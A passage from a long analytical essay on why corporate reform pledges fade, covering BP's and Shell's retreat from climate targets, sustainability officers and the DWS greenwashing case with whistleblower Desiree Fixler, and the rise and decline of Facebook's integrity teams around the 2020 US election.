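Looney had already used his reputation to reduce outside pressure. Late in 2019 he met Mark van Baal, founder of the activist shareholder group Follow This. In *BP vowed to help set the oil and gas industry* (Walt, 2023), van Baal says Looney persuaded him to withdraw a climate resolution by offering to work with him inside BP. Van Baal called BP "the first oil major to walk the walk". He had given up a public vote, which any future chief executive would have had to face, in return for a personal promise from Looney.

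### The retreat of 2023 and the reset of 2025

BP weakened the plan in February 2023 and abandoned most of it two years later.

| Target | August 2020 | February 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas output in 2030, in barrels a day (2.6 million in 2019) | About 1.5 million | About 2.0 million | 2.3–2.5 million |
| Emissions in 2030 from the oil and gas BP produces, compared with 2019 | 35–40% lower | 20–30% lower | Dropped |
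| Emissions in 2030 from BP's own operations, compared with 2019 | 30–35% lower | 50% lower | 45–50% lower |
| Yearly spending on low-carbon or "transition" businesses | About $5 billion by 2030 | $7–9 billion by 2030 | $1.5–2 billion |

The spending figures aren't strictly comparable, because by 2023 BP was counting petrol station shops among its transition businesses.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up oil and gas prices in 2022, and BP's underlying profit more than doubled to $27.7 billion. Looney said the world wanted energy that was "secure and affordable as well as lower carbon", and that continued investment in oil and gas would keep the transition orderly. BP (2023) announced up to $8 billion of extra investment in oil and gas by 2030 and the same amount for its transition businesses. It expected the extra oil and gas investment to add $3–4 billion to its 2030 earnings before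 interest, tax and depreciation, and the extra transition investment to add $2 billion.

Energy security was a real concern. European countries were urgently looking for replacements for Russian gas, and cutting one company's output would not have reduced their demand. But BP was not putting most of its extra earnings from high prices into new supply of any kind. It announced $11.25 billion of share buybacks from its surplus cash for 2022, more than twice the $4.9 billion it invested in transition businesses that year. Van Baal said the oil companies were "back in their comfort zone" and that he would put forward resolutions again.

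Looney resigned in September 2023 because he had not been fully open with the board about past relationships with colleagues. Murray Auchincloss, the chief financial officer, succeeded him. By then investors had less patience with the strategy. Profits from wind and solar had weakened, drivers were buying electric cars more slowly than BP had expected, and BP's share price was falling behind its rivals'. Tom Seng, who teaches business at Texas Christian University, told Fortune (2025) that shareholders across the industry had "revolted" and wanted the returns they had been promised.

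In February 2025 Auchincloss announced what he called a fundamental reset. In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP retired every target it had first announced in August 2020. It named four new ones, for cash flow, debt, costs and returns, and said they would help determine pay. Auchincloss told shareholders at BP's 2025 annual meeting that the company's optimism about a fast transition had been "misplaced". He also argued that the world needed more energy and that demand had never been higher.

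Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to change, bought a stake in BP shortly before the reset. The fund probably reinforced the decision rather than causing it, since BP's chair said the board had been working on the new direction for a year.

The reset reversed BP's plans more than its output. Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) pointed out that the new goal left little room for growth, since the company had produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024. The goal was also 4 to 12 percent below the 2019 level. But it was 800,000 to 1 million barrels a day higher than Looney's original plan for 2030.

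BP has since moved further towards oil and gas. Meg O'Neill, chief executive since April 2026, has put its American biogas business up for sale, although the 2025 reset included plans to expand in biogas. She is also selling BP's North Sea fields, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). In July she reorganised the company into two divisions, one to produce oil and gas (upstream) and one to refine and sell them (downstream). BP's profit more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to $3.2 billion. O'Neill is due to present her own strategy on 15 December, according to The Business Index's *BP’s Meg O’Neill Heads Into Her First Strategy Reveal* (2026).

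### Shell's staff object

Shell's retreat was smaller than BP's, but its employees objected more visibly. In December 2020 the Financial Times reported that several Shell clean energy executives, including the heads of solar and offshore wind, had left amid disagreement over how fast the company should move away from oil.

Two months later Shell published tougher targets. It would cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sold by 20 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, compared with 2016, and its oil output would fall by 1 to 2 percent a year. The departures may have helped, but investors and the plaintiffs in a Dutch lawsuit were also pressing for tougher targets.

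Carbon intensity means emissions per unit of energy, so Shell could have met these targets while emitting more. If a company cuts its intensity by 20 percent and sells 30 percent more energy, its total emissions rise by 4 percent.

Wael Sawan became Shell's chief executive in January 2023. That June he dropped the company's plan to cut oil output each year and said it would keep production steady until 2030. In September two employees posted an open letter to him, later obtained by Reuters, on Shell's internal website. They wrote that they worked at Shell because of its ambition to lead the energy transition, and asked him not to scale back renewables.

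In March 2024 Shell loosened its 2030 intensity target from 20 percent to between 15 and 20 percent and dropped its 2035 target. It said it would sell less electricity than planned and that the pace of the transition was uncertain. It kept its pledge to halve emissions from its own operations by 2030.

Neither the resignations nor the letter prevented Shell's retreat. The executives who resigned had run the low-carbon businesses, so Shell lost some of the people best placed to argue for them later. The letter writers stayed and objected openly, but they had little leverage because Sawan could expect most of Shell's employees to remain, and shareholders were rewarding oil companies for doing the opposite of what the letter asked.

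### Why the pledges gave way

Oil was cheap when Browne set his target in 1998 and when Looney announced his plan in 2020. It was expensive in 2008, when BP retired Browne's target, and in the months before BP weakened Looney's plan. A promise to sell less oil costs a company far more at $100 a barrel than at $40.

The first reversal followed both a rise in prices and Browne's departure, so it is unclear which mattered more. The second is more informative because Looney scaled back his own target while still in charge. High prices and impatient shareholders could therefore weaken a pledge even without a change of chief executive. But Looney kept a planned cut of 25 percent, and the company dropped that target only after he had left and a finance specialist had taken over. A committed chief executive thus seems to have slowed the retreat but been unable to prevent it.

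Profitability also explains why the trading scheme did so well. Browne's 10 percent cut in emissions made money, so it didn't conflict with shareholders' interests. Looney's plan required BP to give up profit. In 2023 BP expected returns of 6 to 8 percent from renewables, before any borrowing, and in 2025 it expected more than 15 percent from oil and gas. On those figures, moving $1 billion from oil and gas to renewables would cost BP at least $70 million a year. A manager who proposed the move would have to persuade the chief executive to accept the lower return at every budget, and the chief executive would have to persuade the shareholders.

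BP's reversal may partly reflect a bad investment plan rather than a lack of commitment. Auchincloss told Blum that the company had chased too many projects and become "wickedly capital-inefficient", and a better-run programme might have kept more support. But bad investments don't explain why BP also dropped its target for the emissions from its oil and gas, which it could have met by producing less oil, without building wind farms.

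### European companies that kept more of their plans

Ørsted, the Danish energy company, made the most complete change. It sold its oil and gas fields in 2017 and became the world's largest developer of offshore wind farms. The Danish state owns just over half of the company, so an investor like Elliott couldn't force it to change course. Government contracts also guaranteed the price of much of its electricity, which made wind profitable. With the fields sold, a later chief executive could not easily return to oil and gas when prices rose. In 2024, after heavy losses in the United States, Ørsted lowered its 2030 target for new wind and solar capacity, but it remained a renewable energy company.

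State ownership isn't enough by itself to keep an oil company to its climate plans. The Norwegian government owns two thirds of Equinor, but in February 2025 the company roughly halved its planned spending on renewables and low-carbon projects and lowered its 2030 target for renewable capacity from 12–16 gigawatts to 10–12.

The French company TotalEnergies kept its goal of producing more than 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. Patrick Pouyanné remained chief executive throughout, which fits the idea that pledges need a sponsor. But the company also planned to increase its oil and gas output by about 3 percent a year. Its electricity business was an addition to oil and gas, as Browne's solar business had been, so rising oil prices gave shareholders less reason to attack it.

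These cases support the explanation based on profits and sponsors, but a plan is also more likely to last if reversing it would be expensive. BP kept spending most of its money on oil and gas, so it could change its plans just by announcing the change.

### The reforms that lasted

The reforms that lasted were mostly cheap, profitable or legally required. BP has counted its greenhouse gas emissions since the 1990s, under every chief executive. In 2025 it kept a target for emissions from its own operations but dropped the much larger one for its products. By then it had cut operational emissions by about 38 percent from their 2019 level, nearly twice its goal for 2025. But Argus Media reported in 2023 that most of the reduction up to then had come from selling assets.

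Methane control has a similar advantage, because methane is the main component of natural gas and a company that stops a leak has more gas to sell. BP's 2020 plan included measuring methane at its major oil and gas processing sites by 2023 and then working to halve its methane intensity, the amount released relative to the gas sold. Methane wasn't among the five sustainability aims BP kept in 2025, though the company said it had built some earlier aims into its ordinary management systems. Engineers may therefore still be doing the work, but outsiders no longer have a headline methane target to hold BP to.

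BP's support for a price on carbon lasted too. BP's internal paper *Blueprint for Carbon Pricing Policy Design* records that the company had publicly favoured one for 20 years. Around 2012, BP stopped preferring trading schemes to taxes because political resistance to trading was growing. A company gives up very little by supporting a law that doesn't yet exist, so this is weak evidence of commitment.

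The trading experiments may have had their most lasting effect outside the two companies. Nicholls reported that Shell's public support for compulsory trading gave environmentalists a useful argument while the European Union was designing its scheme, and that a Shell manager was to chair a committee advising the British government on how to join it. The scheme would very likely have gone ahead without either company, since the legislation was already before the European Parliament. But from 2005 it put a price on emissions from refineries and power stations, and no chief executive could cancel it when oil prices rose.

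## Sustainability officers and the charge of greenwashing

Chief executives announced the climate targets at BP and Shell, but at many large companies a sustainability officer tracks such promises day to day. The officer's main job is to look for problems and suggest improvements, according to INSEAD Knowledge. McKinsey's *Giving sustainability the executive attention it needs* adds coordinating departments and dealing with outside stakeholders to the officer's duties.

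Chief sustainability officers were rare at American companies until recently. There were 29 in 2011, 95 in 2021 and 216 in 2025, but the number fell to 193 in 2026, according to ESG Dive. Companies seem not to be replacing officers who leave.

### Reporting lines, budgets and vetoes

The Conference Board, an American business research group, surveyed more than 100 sustainability executives and found that only a third of chief sustainability officers reported directly to the chief executive, according to Employee Benefit News' *Chief sustainability officers struggle to find their footing*. That share is probably falling. The recruitment firm Weinreb Group (2026) found fewer officers reporting to the chief executive, and Trellis' *State of the Sustainability Profession 2026* (2026) found them moving to the legal and finance departments. Lawyers tend to judge a proposal by the liability it creates,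 as Liggett's general counsel did with the safer cigarette.

Sustainability teams average about 20 people, and 80 percent of the officers in Weinreb Group's survey said their budgets had held steady or grown since January 2025. But a company's emissions depend mostly on much larger budgets, such as those for new plants. According to Sustainable Brands, sustainability work in many companies is still concentrated in reporting, compliance and isolated projects, with little connection to investment decisions. Some officers don't control all of their own budget. Deloitte's *2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Benchmarking Survey Report* (2026) found that officers in consumer industries control more of theirs than officers elsewhere.

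An officer whose job is to advise and coordinate normally has no veto. *Best Practices for Corporate Sustainability Teams* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the most common recommendation for involving other departments is a joint steering committee. Such a committee lets the officer argue with the people who run the business, but they can still refuse.

### Whether the post changes conduct

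The best-known study of the question, *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility* (Fu, Tang and Chen, 2020), is fairly encouraging. It covered more than 400 large listed American companies. Those with a chief sustainability officer took more actions counted as socially responsible, such as investing to cut carbon emissions, and fewer counted as irresponsible, such as polluting.

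It is hard to know how much of this the officers caused, because companies don't create the post at random. Suppose a company usually breaks pollution rules four times a year. One year it breaks them eight times, the newspapers notice, and it appoints an officer. The next year it is back to four. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the officer halved the violations, even if the officer did nothing. But a researcher who compared companies during the bad year would find that those with officers polluted more, and might conclude that the post was useless or harmful. The scandal may also have brought in regulators, who could have improved the company's conduct without the officer. A cleaner test would be to study companies that lost their officer for an unrelated reason, such as illness.

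Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that diversity programmes worked better when someone was responsible for the result. This is stronger evidence about posts that carry such responsibility in general. However, promoting more women rarely reduces a company's main source of income, as selling less oil would for an oil company.

Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg followed five large Australian companies for about ten years, and their findings in *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) are much less encouraging. The companies began with ambitious statements about climate change, then gradually adapted them to ordinary business concerns such as costs and customers. Five companies are too few to give a rate of failure, but the study shows how a programme can fade without anyone deciding to end it.

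### How sustainability managers explain their work to themselves

For the earlier paper *"Hippies on the Third Floor"* (2012), Wright, Nyberg and David Grant interviewed sustainability managers and consultants in large companies. The interviewees moved between three identities. They tried to win colleagues over as a "green change agent" and talked about costs and profits as a "rational manager". Many also thought of themselves as a "committed activist", though they might show this only to friends or outside work.

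These people are much like Meyerson and Scully's tempered radicals, and switching identities helped them live with a job that only partly matched their beliefs. They could describe a setback as a sacrifice or as one stage in a longer struggle. This probably kept some capable people in their jobs. It also made it harder for them to recognise that they were failing, since they could explain almost any number of defeats as part of that struggle.

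### Desiree Fixler's objections at DWS

In June 2020 DWS, a German asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, hired Desiree Fixler as its sustainability chief. She reported to the chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, who called the appointment a "huge step", according to Funds Europe's *DWS creates global sustainability officer role* (2020). Reporting to him gave her the direct access that most sustainability officers lack.

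DWS told clients that it used ESG (environmental, social and governance) information throughout its business. A policy it adopted in 2018 and later published required analysts to consider ESG risks when they recommended investments. A tool called the ESG Engine graded companies from A to F for them. But according to *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the team responsible for the policy at first consisted of one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy.

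In 2019 DWS paid a trade magazine to print an interview in which one of the firm's American executives said that "every" investment team used the tool. The marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the magazine printed the original word and nobody at DWS noticed.

Fixler began by reviewing how DWS handled ESG. She wanted to know how Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 in an alleged fraud, had ended up in an ESG fund. The tool had given Wirecard a B for business ethics until the month of its collapse. On 4 November Fixler told the executive board that the tool also failed to identify companies that made money from coal and fracking, according to *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank’s DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated by Fox Business. Two weeks later Wöhrmann told the annual meeting that the process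 went "far beyond previous industry standards".

Some of her colleagues agreed with her in private. The head of research wrote of ESG in January 2021, "We do risk management, and we do it badly." An internal assessment the next month concluded that "only a small fraction of the investment platform" applied ESG integration. The policy team had also sampled research notes from 2020 and found that about 54 percent of those on shares and 21 percent of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria.

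DWS was then preparing an annual report that would describe €459 billion, more than half of the money it managed, as "ESG integrated". Fixler says that she objected to the figure and proposed changes, and that DWS adopted none of them. DWS fired her on 11 March 2021, one day before publishing the report, which listed her hiring as evidence of the company's progress.

DWS said it fired Fixler because her office had not made enough progress on an action plan. It also said that an outside firm had investigated her complaint and found no substance to it. The emails don't establish why DWS fired her, but they strongly support what she had said about the tool and the policy.

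### The investigations and penalties

Fixler took her story to the Wall Street Journal, which published it on 1 August 2021. The SEC opened an investigation the same day. When news emerged later that month that the German regulator BaFin and American prosecutors were also investigating, DWS's shares fell by as much as 14.2 percent in a day, according to InvestmentNews' *Deutsche Bank’s DWS rejects claims it overstated ESG assets*.

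About 50 German officials raided the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank in May 2022, according to Hetzner (2022), and Wöhrmann resigned. In September 2023 DWS's American subsidiary agreed to pay $19 million over its ESG statements, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The $25 million figure in some accounts includes $6 million for unrelated failings in money-laundering controls, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023).

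Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million in April 2025. Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025) reports that, according to the prosecutors, DWS's claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG in its "DNA" did not match reality. DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". The prosecutors treated the offence as negligence, IPE reported, and the SEC didn't need to prove intent either.

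DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* makes a fair point in the company's defence. The SEC found that DWS couldn't show its analysts were consistently considering ESG, but did not find that they weren't. An analyst could have thought about a company's pollution and left it out of the note. Even so, DWS had told clients that its analysts followed the policy when it had no reliable way to know.

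The fines were small compared with the market. ESG funds brought in 40 percent of DWS's €21 billion of net new money in the first half of 2021, or about €8.4 billion. At an assumed fee of 0.25 percent a year, that money alone would earn DWS €21 million annually. Nobody knows how much of it came in because of the misleading claims. The fall in the share price probably cost DWS's owners far more than the fines.

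DWS stopped using the "ESG integrated" label and added an ESG section to its research template. In its next annual report it claimed only €115 billion of ESG assets, 75 percent less than before, according to Gordon's *Fixler ‘won the battle’ on ESG against DWS, Robert Eccles says*. Most of the €344 billion drop came from relabelling assets rather than selling them, and DWS may have held much the same investments as before. Fixler's disclosure clearly made DWS more honest, but there is much less evidence that it made DWS's investments greener.

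Fixler's career suffered badly for it. She told the Oxford professor Robert Eccles, a friend who interviewed her for *'A Whistleblower's Tale' As Told By Desiree Fixler*, that finance executives wanted her advice for free but were afraid to hire her. She eventually built a career from consulting and paid speeches.

She also lost a possible reward, which under American law could have been 10 to 30 percent of the $19 million penalty. Fixler spent two years and more than 100 hours helping the SEC, according to *Media-First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award* (Wanamaker, 2026). But she filed her formal report on 4 August 2021, a day after SEC staff contacted her, so the SEC ruled in April 2026 that her help was not "voluntary" under its rules. On her behalf, Kohn and Yoder asked a federal appeals court to review the decision (*Petition for Review*, 2026). The SEC could not have raised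 this objection if she had filed her report in the four months before the article appeared.

### Tariq Fancy and the case against the work itself

Tariq Fancy was chief investment officer for sustainable investing at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, from 2018 to 2019. In *The Secret Diary of a "Sustainable Investor"* (2021), he argued that sustainable investing does little good even when nobody lies about it. If a fund sells its shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, and the company keeps drilling. Fund managers must also pursue returns for their clients, so they use ESG information when it helps returns and mostly ignore it otherwise.

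Defenders reply that a company's cost of raising money rises if enough investors avoid it. This is true in principle, but the investors who remain can profit from the lower share price, which limits the effect.

Fancy's more serious charge was that sustainable investing distracts people from regulation. He compared it to giving a cancer patient wheatgrass juice, which is harmless unless the patient delays chemotherapy because of it. Fancy thought governments had to change the rules, for example by taxing carbon, and that talk of responsible investing made this seem less urgent.

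Some experimental evidence supports him. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve. The support is indirect because they weren't studying investment funds. The findings also suggest that accurate claims would do much less harm than exaggerated ones. If so, Fixler's demand for honesty would partly answer Fancy's objection.

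### Ignored, or useful to the firm

Critics of sustainability officers make two charges that are easy to confuse. They say that companies ignore the officers, and that the officers make companies look more responsible than they are. Both charges fit DWS, whose annual report mentioned Fixler's appointment but omitted her objections.

The charges call for different remedies. If nobody listens to the officer, the company could provide a bigger budget and a direct line to the chief executive. But Fixler had the direct line and several meetings with the board, so access isn't enough. An officer who could refuse to sign off the ESG figures in an annual report would have a veto.

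If the problem is that a sustainability officer gives the company cover, a more senior and better-qualified officer may make it worse by reassuring outsiders more. There is no direct evidence that anyone invested in DWS because of Fixler. But Westphal and Zajac found that investors rewarded companies for announcing pay plans they never carried out, which makes it plausible that appointments work the same way.

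A sustainability officer whose reputation helps shield a company from criticism can also become a credible critic of it. DWS had publicly presented Fixler as its sustainability expert, which made it hard to dismiss her as uninformed. A junior analyst with the same emails might have struggled to get a newspaper's attention.

### What published claims make possible

Sustainability officers have a good reply to both charges. Much of their work is getting companies to publish targets and data that outsiders can then hold them to. The SEC's case depended on such statements. The agency compared DWS's published policy, its answers to prospective clients and the magazine interview with what its analysts were doing. The 54 and 21 percent figures came from the company's own ESG staff, whose routine checks produced some of the regulator's best evidence.

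A charge of greenwashing only works if the company's claim is specific enough to be wrong. Prosecutors could test DWS's claim to be a "leader" only because it had also described its methods in detail. The SEC penalised the gap between what DWS said and what it did, so a company could avoid the same penalty by promising less. Trellis found that companies were talking less about sustainability in 2026, although their public commitments were holding steady. Companies can also drop a target before it falls due, as BP did.

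Audits offer less protection against greenwashing than they seem to. DWS defended its 2020 annual report, which contained the €459 billion figure, by pointing out that KPMG had audited it. But an auditor who checks a company's accounts doesn't necessarily check whether its analysts read an ESG rating before they recommend a share.

Outsiders may also need inside information to find out whether a company has kept a promise. Deutsche Bank, DWS's parent, pledged to end its exposure to coal mining worldwide by 2025. The commitment was unusually clear and had a deadline, but Rosner (2026) needed leaked files to report in November 2026, in *Leaked files show Deutsche Bank undermined its climate pledges*, that the bank had kept financing polluting industries.

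## Facebook's integrity teams, 2016–2025

Facebook's integrity teams worked on reducing harms such as election manipulation, harassment and fake accounts. Unlike most sustainability officers, they could change their company's product. Their engineers and data scientists worked on the ranking system that determines which posts nearly three billion people see first.

### Why the teams grew

In 2016 a Facebook researcher, Monica Lee, found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. She concluded that 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, reported that the company wouldn't say what it had done about the problem.

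After the 2016 US election, public anger over false news stories and Russian interference led Facebook to spend heavily on integrity work. It hired 40,000 content moderators, became the world's leading funder of outside fact-checkers and spent $280 million on an independent Oversight Board, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025). Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed the new integrity teams and a task force called Common Ground, which looked for ways to make the site less polarising. Eli Pariser, an outside adviser on the subject, remembered the mood as a sincere "Oh man, what if we really did mess up the world?"

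### How integrity work was done

Integrity teams usually began a project by choosing a harm, such as hate speech, and a way to measure it, often the number of times people saw it. Engineers then trained a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and decided what to do with the posts it flagged.

The classifiers were weak. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that when Facebook set its hate speech classifier so that 95 percent of the posts it flagged were hate speech, it caught about 1 percent of all hate speech. To catch 10 percent, Facebook would have to accept that less than a quarter of flagged posts were hate speech. For every 10,000 hateful posts, this would raise the number caught from 100 to 1,000, but also raise the number of harmless posts flagged from about 5 to more than 3,000.

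Facebook couldn't reasonably delete posts on that basis, so integrity staff preferred to demote them, showing them lower in people's feeds. In one version, a post with a 10 percent chance of being hate speech dropped by 10 percent. These details come from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of Congress's January 6th Committee, who had subpoenaed Facebook's documents and interviewed employees.

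Facebook staff next planned to test three ways of slowing the spread of reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. In the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, they would apply these measures to 3 percent of users for a month and compare the results with a control group of 1 percent.

The last step was a launch review, which staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Every significant ranking change needed approval from engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, said it addressed a reasonable fear that overzealous engineers would let their politics influence the site. If the reviewers disagreed, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided. A former employee described his power over the company as dictatorial, according to Fortune (2021).

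### The problem with reshared posts

In January 2018, for example, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's feed would favour posts that started "meaningful interactions" between people. Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on the site. But Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that Facebook was also worried about a decline in comments and other activity.

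Staff measured success in points for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. A post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 20 substantial comments would earn 610, even if all the comments were angry. Staff built the first version of the ranking system in just over a month, according to CNN, though Facebook said it had tested several versions before launch.

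Facebook's researchers soon noticed harm. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led the party to make 80 percent of its posts negative, up from half. Researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed slowing "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on one part of the ranking formula:

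value of a post = a × upstream interactions + b × downstream interactions

Upstream interactions are those Facebook expects from the person seeing the post, and downstream interactions come from people further along the chain of reshares. Reducing *b*, the weight on downstream interactions, gives a post less of a boost for being likely to provoke strangers. In early tests on political and health posts, this change reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020.

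Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She told colleagues that he didn't think they could "go broad" and wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a measure of what was good for users, but Zuckerberg was citing it as a reason not to fix the harm it had caused. In August 2021, after user surveys and criticism over the Capitol attack, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to share or comment on political posts.

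Zuckerberg's refusal may have had some technical merit. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who wanted Facebook to do more about harmful content, thought that reducing *b* was inefficient because it also penalised harmless posts. He warned that other teams would find ways around the reduction because Facebook still judged their experiments by total engagement. He preferred to demote harmful posts directly, but Zuckerberg had limited that as well, again because of MSI, and later allowed direct demotions at full strength only in emergencies.

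In April 2020 staff also showed Zuckerberg a plan to demote pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 19 percent of page views but 64 percent of views of misinformation from pages. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* reports that staff stopped prioritizing the plan after hearing his feedback, even though they expected no loss of likes or daily visits. Facebook said early results had shown no significant benefit. Zuckerberg approved several other proposals at the same meeting.

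In 2021 a senator asked Facebook who resolved conflicts between growth and integrity targets. Facebook (2021) replied that safety was "an important part of our assessment of overall app health" but did not name anyone.

### The policy team's two jobs

Facebook's public policy team dealt with politicians and also reviewed changes to ranking and enforcement. Its head was Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. Integrity staff had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait headlines affected conservatives more. Republicans were already accusing Facebook of bias.

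In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led integrity work on the news feed, proposed "Sparing Sharing", a change that would reduce the most active accounts' influence on the ranking system. Someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts tended to be partisan and sometimes looked like bots. According to people who heard him, Kaplan objected that the change might hurt a troop of Girl Scouts promoting their cookies. Kaplan didn't remember saying this, but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change at a fifth of the proposed strength and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again. Uribe left within the year. Cox, the remaining staff's most senior supporter, left in 2019 over a different disagreement.

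Cunningham described the wider pattern in *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo he posted for colleagues when he left in December 2020. He wrote that the public policy and communications teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political figures. In July 2020, for example, reviewers vetoed a change to group recommendations because politicians who lost traffic might accuse Facebook of bias during the election. Policy staff had also challenged penalties for publishers, mostly large conservative ones, that repeatedly shared misinformation, and Facebook had overturned many of them.

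Cunningham proposed a firewall like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side. Policy staff could still explain decisions to politicians but would have no part in making them. One colleague agreed with most of this but feared it could "hasten our own demise", since an offended government might tax Facebook or break it up. Another thought the company was already removing too much speech.

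A firewall between the two functions might not have been enough. Another colleague pointed out that Twitter already had one, but the January 6th Committee staff found that fear of political reprisals also made Twitter reluctant to enforce its rules. The committee's investigators had expected to find social media companies protecting their profits, but they write in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that resistance to safety measures around the 2020 election was more often political. The two motives overlap, because politicians who are angry at a company can pass laws that cost it money.

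### Civic Integrity and the 2020 election

Samidh Chakrabarti led Civic Integrity, the team responsible for protecting elections and political debate. Its members took an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's", according to the TIME article *How Facebook Forced a Reckoning* (2021). Before the 2020 election, they developed 63 "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of harmful posts in an emergency.

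Zuckerberg and other sceptics eventually accepted these measures. Some had first been proposed as permanent changes, so calling them temporary may have helped get them approved. The temporary label also made them easy to remove. Facebook switched off at least 34 in December 2020, after its metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels, then restored many when rioters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

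| Measure | Switched on, 2020 | Switched off, 2020 | After the Capitol attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Never | Made permanent |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | Made permanent |
| Limit how many group invitations one person can send | Mid-October | 16 December | Restored, then dropped |
| Demote people who repeatedly share misinformation | 5 November | 3 December | Restored for two weeks |
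| Demote probable hate speech | 5 November | Weakened 9 December | Strengthened, then kept in a modified form |
| Favour more reliable news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | Restored for about a month |

The limit cut the number of invitations a person could send each day from perhaps 2,250 to 100. Facebook later calculated that lower limits had reduced the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent but had no statistically significant effect on the harms the company cared about most. In February 2021 the growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the measures that affected groups.

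But an average is a poor way to judge such a limit. If the limit halves the growth of ten dangerous groups out of 100,000, the average level of hate speech barely changes, while the loss of new members shows up across the whole site. Facebook's analysts partly recognized this problem. They pointed out that on 4 November the limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the first "Stop the Steal" group, which spread the false claim that Donald Trump had won the election.

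Facebook removed that group within a day, but took action against only 43 of the 321 similar groups that appeared in November. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study false claims about the election. He said his manager, Guy Rosen, refused because even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action". Nobody can tell whether stronger measures would have prevented the attack, because television and the president were spreading the same claims.

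### The end of Civic Integrity

On 2 December 2020 Rosen announced that Civic Integrity's staff, roughly 300 people according to The Information, would join a larger organisation called Central Integrity. Chakrabarti took leave and left the company the following year. In Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Frances Haugen, who later leaked thousands of internal documents, says she contacted a reporter the day the team was dissolved.

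Rosen told TIME, "We did not disband Civic Integrity", and said the change would apply the team's work to other subjects, such as health. Managers had been planning it for months and had asked Chakrabarti for comments, so it wasn't simply a punishment for his requests after the election. But former employees told The Washington Post that managers had tired of the team's criticism, according to an excerpt published by Nieman Lab, and some of Rosen's messages support them. He had told Chakrabarti that he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams, which Chakrabarti took as a warning against dissent. Rosen also assured the head of News Feed that the reorganisation would address his team's "rocky relationship" with Civic Integrity. Bad management presumably caused some of that friction, but a team that asks others to accept slower growth will cause friction even if everyone behaves well.

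Facebook also argued that it had spent billions of dollars and hired tens of thousands of people to prevent harm, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its integrity teams could still have lost influence, because moderators who remove posts have no say in how the site ranks them. *What's worse than an insurrection?*, a critique by the campaign group Accountable Tech, quotes New York Times reporting that more than 300 people worked on the 2020 election, but only about 60 focused mainly on elections in 2022. The comparison is rough, since others split their time and 2022 wasn't a presidential election year.

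The better evidence is that by 2022 Zuckerberg had stopped meeting election staff every week, and they met the head of global affairs instead. Chakrabarti noticed that Meta, as the company was by then called, didn't mention any temporary ranking changes in its plans for that year's elections. Most of the work seems to have continued, as Meta said, but the people doing it had less access to the person who could approve their most important proposals.

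### Protections that outlasted the team

Some of Civic Integrity's work survived. Before Facebook stopped recommending political groups, 14.6 percent of its political group recommendations were for groups it later removed for breaking the rules, compared with 0.8 percent of its recommendations for other groups. The change therefore dealt with much of the problem Lee had identified in 2016, though Facebook did not make it permanent until more than four years later, after a riot.

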